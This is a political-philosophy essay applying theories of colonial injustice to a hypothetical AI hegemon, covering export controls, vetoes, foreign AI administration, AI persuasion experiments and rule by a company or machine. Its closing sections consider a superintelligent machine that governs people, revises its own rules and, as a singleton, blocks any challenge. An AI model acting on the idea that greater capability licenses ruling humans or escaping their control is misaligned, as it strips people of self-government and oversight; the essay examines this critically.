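*On Relational Injustice* is mainly about the possibility that an act can wrong someone even when it benefits them. In its central example, a racist manager turns a homeless man away from a shelter on a freezing night. The shelter then collapses and kills everyone inside. The man is better off for having been turned away, but he still has good reason to resent how the manager treated him. If he had known the shelter would collapse, he would have been glad to be turned away, but that would not have excused the manager.

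*On Relational Injustice* argues that benefits do not make up for a wrong if the wrongdoer did not intend them as compensation. This works for the shelter manager, who saved the man by accident, and for any colonial power that built railways for its own trade. It works less well against A if A rules entirely for V's good. The paper also argues that material gains cannot repair an unequal relationship, just as money cannot buy love or respect. That still applies to A, since V's people could double their incomes and remain just as subordinate. This second argument shows that the gains do not remove the wrong, though they might still outweigh it.

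This affects what the two countries would owe each other if A left. On this view, compensation is real only if the two sides relate as equals, the wrongdoer sincerely wishes to make amends, and both sides accept the amends as adequate. The hospitals A built while it ruled V do not meet these conditions, so A could not offer them in place of an apology. If V never asked for the hospitals, it would not owe A for them. But V could not claim compensation for lost income, because by stipulation its people earned more under A.

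### Do these accounts put groups before people?

None of the accounts condemns every version of the case in which A's rule gives V's people longer and safer lives. Ypi comes closest, but even she thinks the wrong can end once V's people come to affirm the union on fair terms. An account that condemned every version would be the one most damaged by the objection that a philosopher who condemns such rule must care more about V than about the people in it.

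The objection also assumes that only a group could have a complaint against someone who makes all its members better off. But Maya has a complaint against Owen even though she belongs to no relevant group. A normative individualist can count having a say among people's interests, alongside health and wealth. Stilz, Renzo and republicans all appeal to interests of this kind.

Maya's case is easier than V's because she alone bears the losses from her independence. Suppose a woman in V has no interest in politics, and her baby is alive because of a clinic that A runs. If V becomes independent and the clinic closes, her neighbours gain the self-government they wanted and her baby may die. Saying that self-government is in individuals' interests does not resolve this conflict between individuals.

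Self-governing countries regularly impose harms like this on their citizens. If a rich, well-run country offered to govern a poor democracy, most people would think the democracy could refuse, even though some of its citizens would die younger as a result. But the woman's claim still counts, and a philosopher who thinks A's rule is only a pro tanto wrong can give her claim great weight.

How much the baby's case supports colonial rule depends on why the clinic would close after independence. If the colonial power could keep paying for the clinic but would choose not to, it cannot use the baby as a reason for governing the country. If the clinic could not work without the colonial administration, the woman has a strong case for asking the colonial power to stay until the colony can run the clinic itself.

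## Which accounts would condemn an AI hegemon

If one state's AI were far better than anyone else's, hospitals, banks and armies in many other countries might come to depend on it. That state could become an AI hegemon, able to make decisions for other countries without their agreement. No state is clearly in that position in December 2026. The United States comes closest, since American companies build the strongest models and design the best chips, while the best Chinese models are some months behind.

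### Proposals for a dominant power

The most extreme possibility is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could prevent arms races and other disasters that arise because independent powers fail to coordinate. He also warns that if it went bad, no other societies would be left to compete with it, take in its refugees or inspire reform. A hegemon that controlled only a few matters would not be a singleton, and a world republic in which no one people ranked above the others would be a singleton without a hegemon.

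Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something closer to hegemony in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to become militarily superior and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. He called this strategy an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that others privately call it "hegemony", and argues that the strategy is against America's own security interests. A critic in *Current Affairs* thinks the strategy rests on a "shockingly simplistic" division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

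In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that a coalition dominant in powerful AI could contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. He also wrote that such dominance would be dangerous in the wrong hands. If one country's military alone controlled this kind of AI, other countries would be "outsmarted at every turn", like mice at war with humans.

By June, Amodei had added detail to the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says members of the coalition should share chips freely with each other and deny them to adversaries, which would increase both the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and ideally the whole world would eventually join. He does not propose that the coalition govern anyone outside it.

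In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Jordan Ryan objects that developing countries appear in this plan only as recipients of benefits, although they are among the most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. He thinks those who must comply with rules should have some part in making them. This is close to Ypi's demand for equal and reciprocal terms, though Ryan isn't writing about colonialism.

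### Four arrangements

Some of the ways a hegemon could use its lead resemble colonial rule much more than others. Suppose Portugal is a working democracy with no AI to match the hegemon's. In each of the following cases, the Portuguese end up healthier and richer than they would otherwise have been, but most of them object to the arrangement.

- *Access.* Portugal may use the hegemon's best AI if it meets the hegemon's conditions, and the hegemon can cut it off.
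- *Veto.* Portugal may not build powerful AI or certain weapons without the hegemon's permission.
- *Administration.* The hegemon's law puts its AI systems in charge of Portugal's taxes, benefits and police. Portugal remains a separate country.
- *Incorporation.* The hegemon annexes Portugal and gives its people equal votes.

The table shows whether each case has the feature each theory objects to. These philosophers wrote about colonies, not AI, so the entries and the verdicts in the rest of the discussion are inferences from their theories.

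| Account | Feature it objects to | Access | Veto | Administration | Incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypi | An imposed or unequal association | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stilz | Institutions people do not affirm | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes, at first |
| Pettit | Power its subjects do not control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Renzo | Legal authority over another people's decisions | No | In part | Yes | No |
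| Agrawal and Buchanan | A judgement that people are incompetent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Theories about results or votes are easier to apply. Weltman would ask only whether each arrangement made the world more just. A democrat who cares about equal votes would condemn the administration, because the Portuguese have no say in the law behind it, but would accept the incorporation.

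### Access on the hegemon's conditions

The United States already has some power of this kind. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt. A Malaysian company may therefore need US permission to equip a data centre in Malaysia when a qualifying American competitor there does not. BIS (2026), the US agency that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop people from getting round existing restrictions by using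 computers in third countries.

This is not colonial rule, since Malaysians still make Malaysia's laws. They may not even have a complaint. Stilz rejects the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016, which mattered a great deal to them, but she thinks the choice was Harvard's to make, provided it did not discriminate unjustly. A hegemon could similarly claim that it may choose who uses the AI it has built.

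The comparison would be closer if Harvard could also stop other universities from admitting the people it had rejected. The American rule does something like this, since it can block a deal between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer. Ypi could add that the terms aren't reciprocal, because no Malaysian official decides which chips Americans may install in Texas. An instrumentalist would object to the conditions on their results alone if they kept a medical system from people who would die without it.

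Renzo would probably not call conditional access colonial. If Portugal accepted harsh conditions because falling behind would be too damaging, that would still be its own decision, like taking a loan on harsh terms.

A republican would object mainly that the hegemon can cut people off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for all its customers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical computer systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The US government evidently recognized the same problem when its own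 forces were at risk. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depended.

Lovett and Pettit would judge the two American measures differently. The June order was more arbitrary than the November rule under Lovett's definition, because no settled procedure governed the order, whereas companies can read the rule and apply for a licence. Both measures are objectionable under Pettit's definition, because the foreigners they affect have no control over them.

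### A veto, and the comparison with policing

A veto over AI and weapons would leave most of Portugal's laws unchanged, at least at first. Stilz could say that the Portuguese still have institutions of their own to affirm, and Renzo that they still make most of their own decisions. But how much the veto covers depends on what people use AI for. If hospitals, schools and courts run on it, a hegemon that decides which systems Portugal may build has a good deal of control over how Portugal governs itself.

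A defender of the veto could compare it to policing. Valentini points out that an officer may stop an attacker without the attacker's consent. If powerful AI would let a small laboratory design a plague, somebody must be able to stop that laboratory wherever it is. Bostrom imagines a machine singleton that might do little more than this, enforcing a few background conditions such as security while remaining almost undetectable in daily life.

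Stilz's work gives the defence some support. She holds that a people's right to govern itself extends only as far as justice to others allows, and that international courts or regulators could hold states to their duties without giving everyone affected a vote. Nobody has a right to build a plague, so a power that only prevented one would not take away any decision that belonged to the Portuguese.

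This justifies having someone enforce the rule, but it is a weaker case for letting the hegemon do it. Police officers are bound by the laws they enforce and answer to courts. A hegemon that forbids others to build dangerous AI while building its own is more like a man who has confiscated his neighbours' guns and kept his own. Anyone may stop a person who is about to poison a well, but that doesn't give them a standing right to search every house in the village.

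A defender of the hegemon can reply that no world court can do the job and that a catastrophe could happen before one can. That is a good reason to use the power in an emergency, even if using it is a pro tanto wrong. It is also a reason for the hegemon to help create a common authority and hand the power over to it. Ryan would give the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond a single coalition. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, a system designed for rivals as well as friends. He admits that inspection is harder in biology, where talks on verifying the biological weapons ban collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

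The nuclear treaty is also less equal than his use of it suggests, because it allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons. But the other members chose to join and may withdraw on three months' notice, while the Portuguese in this example have no choice about joining and cannot withdraw.

The hegemon's power would also be hard to keep narrow. The same computers can design a vaccine or a pathogen, so a hegemon looking for pathogens would have to watch vaccine laboratories too. Its purposes may also widen. Amodei hopes that a coalition could limit what autocracies do to their own people with AI. The theories of Pettit, Buchanan and Valentini would permit this, since they give unjust states little protection. But it involves judging how another country is governed, which is closer to the trusteeship Mill defended than to stopping someone from making a pathogen.

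### Foreign systems in charge

Putting the hegemon's systems in charge of Portugal's administration would be much more like colonial rule, even if no foreign official ever went to Lisbon. The hegemon's law keeps the systems in place, and Portuguese courts have to accept their rulings. The Portuguese survive as a distinct people with their own taxes and laws, but another political community determines what those are. That fits Renzo's account of the colonial wrong almost exactly. Hardly anyone calls it colonial when governments buy foreign software, and if Portugal's parliament had chosen the systems, could change their instructions and could replace them, the decisions would still be Portugal's.

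The case is harder if Portugal has a legal right to cancel the system, but after twenty years nobody in the country remembers how to run a tax office. Under Renzo's test of legal authority, this would involve no colonial wrong. A republican would object if the hegemon could get its way by threatening to withdraw the system.

Automation also creates a difficulty for theories that appeal to people's cooperation. Stilz regards a state as its citizens' work partly because officials could achieve little without ordinary people's help. Colonial governments also depended on local clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, and Gandhi's campaigns in India worked by asking people to withhold their cooperation. Amodei makes a similar point about autocracies, which have so far needed people to carry out their orders. A government that collected taxes automatically and policed the streets with drones would need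 far less from its subjects. They would lose one of their best means of resistance and, however well the government treated them, would have less reason to see the state as something they were doing together.

An AI hegemon is a problem for Renzo, who thinks a colonised people remains a group agent because its members keep its institutions running. If machines ran them instead, the Portuguese might no longer act as a group at all. Renzo compares annexation to a coma and colonial rule to hypnosis, and the position of the Portuguese would be closer to the coma.

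Agrawal and Buchanan would need to know why the hegemon installed the system. If it did so because the system might make fewer mistakes than any human official, that implies no contempt for the Portuguese in particular. But if the hegemon's own citizens may overrule the system and the Portuguese may not, the hegemon is treating the Portuguese as minors, whatever it thinks of them.

### Winning support with AI

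Annexing Portugal and giving its people equal votes would remove that difference in treatment but would not give them much power. If the United States were the hegemon, the Portuguese would be about 3 per cent of the union's population, so a republican might doubt that they had any real control. Ypi would condemn the forced merger. Renzo would too, but as annexation rather than colonial rule. Stilz argues that even a global democracy would undercut its own legitimacy if it merged an unwilling people into a larger one. Her example is the Navajo Nation, but the argument would apply equally to Bostrom's world republic.

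Ypi and Stilz both allow that a forced union can become acceptable if its people come to support it. A hegemon might use persuasive AI to produce that support.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how persuasive AI is, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. Compared with a non-political chat, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than the debaters'.

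In the second experiment, coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did only as well as the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues think its advantage came from the number of factual claims it could make. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In the third experiment, the AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

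Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Hidden persuasion in everyday use has had much less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey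 experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have the persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI's success in experiments has carried over to real politics.

A hegemon that ran Portugal's schools and benefit offices might be able to force people to have the conversation. It could also hold the conversations just before a vote, while an effect that fades within months would still be strong. Stilz's preference for repeated votes offers some protection against a single burst of persuasion, but not if the hegemon repeats the persuasion before every vote. Amodei fears that an AI that had known someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions, and an eight-week experiment about one policy can't rule that out.

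Support won through AI persuasion can still have value. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If the Portuguese came to favour the union because an AI gave them good arguments for it, Stilz should count their support as affirmation, as she would if they had read the arguments in a newspaper. But people may be poor at inspecting reasons that arrive so quickly. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could barely tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims.

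The hegemon might also control the AI its opponents had to use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could bias a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If every good model refused to make the case for Portuguese independence, a vote to stay would be weak evidence of what the Portuguese wanted, even with a free press and an honest vote count. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. The Portuguese would need something similar before anyone could treat their support for the union as freely given.

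### When the hegemon's own citizens lose control

Citizens of the hegemon might not control these systems either. After the Chinese Communist Party, Amodei worries most about democracies that are competitive in AI, because a small number of people could turn weapons and surveillance on the population without anyone else's cooperation.

Portugal's own history suggests that the Portuguese had a special complaint against the hegemon even though everybody lived under the same machines, which a defender of the hegemon might deny. Portugal was a dictatorship for most of the half-century before 1974, and the same secret police worked in Lisbon and in Angola. Yet few people think Angolans had less to complain about because voters in Lisbon had no real choice either. Renzo can explain this because, on his view, the Portuguese under the dictatorship suffered a malfunction in their own political community,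 while Angolans were under the control of someone else's. Republicans would say that both were dominated, which is true but does not distinguish their complaints.

In 1974 Portuguese officers who were tired of fighting in Africa overthrew that dictatorship, and by the end of 1975 all of Portugal's African colonies were independent. Automation could remove this check on colonial rule, because an army of drones would not tire of a war and turn against its government.

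### When the ruler is a company or a machine

Amodei also worries about AI companies, and compares them to the British East India Company, which took on some functions of a state. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he admits that this is awkward for the head of an AI company to say. He thinks these companies have the computers, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with huge numbers of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

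A company is not a political community, so on the usual definition it cannot exercise colonial rule by itself. The East India Company is not a clear exception, because it governed under charters from the British state. Leopold's Congo is a better test, because it belonged to the king personally and not to Belgium, yet most people would call it colonial. Renzo, who defines the wrong as control by another political community, would have to relax that condition or call Leopold's rule something other than colonial. Ypi has less difficulty with the case, since she starts from Kant's attack on trading companies. Pettit's account needs no change, because he already lists multinational corporations among the powers that can dominate a people.

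If the ruler were a machine that answered to nobody, no people would rank above any other. Angolans would no longer have the complaint they had against the Portuguese, but both peoples might have a complaint against the machine. A republican's judgment would depend largely on whether people could still change the machine's instructions. If they could, it would be a tool for carrying out rules they controlled, but if it could revise the rules as it saw fit, it would be their master even if it ruled kindly.

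Stilz's theory is more open to such a ruler, since what Stilz allows for a wise monarch could also hold for a wise machine if people kept some way of withdrawing their support. But Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, because surveillance and other technologies could prevent any challenge from within. People could not withdraw their support from such a singleton, even if they had given it gladly.

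Europeans were wrong to assume that Africans and Asians could not manage their own affairs, but a superintelligent machine might be right that it would govern better than any human government. That would not show that humans are incapable of governing themselves. An adult can manage her own money even if her accountant would do it better. Agrawal and Buchanan could therefore object if the machine treated people as incapable merely because it was more capable.

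Mill would find it harder to condemn an AI hegemon. If a machine could improve people everywhere more than any other government could, his defence of British rule in India would justify the machine's rule over the British as well.
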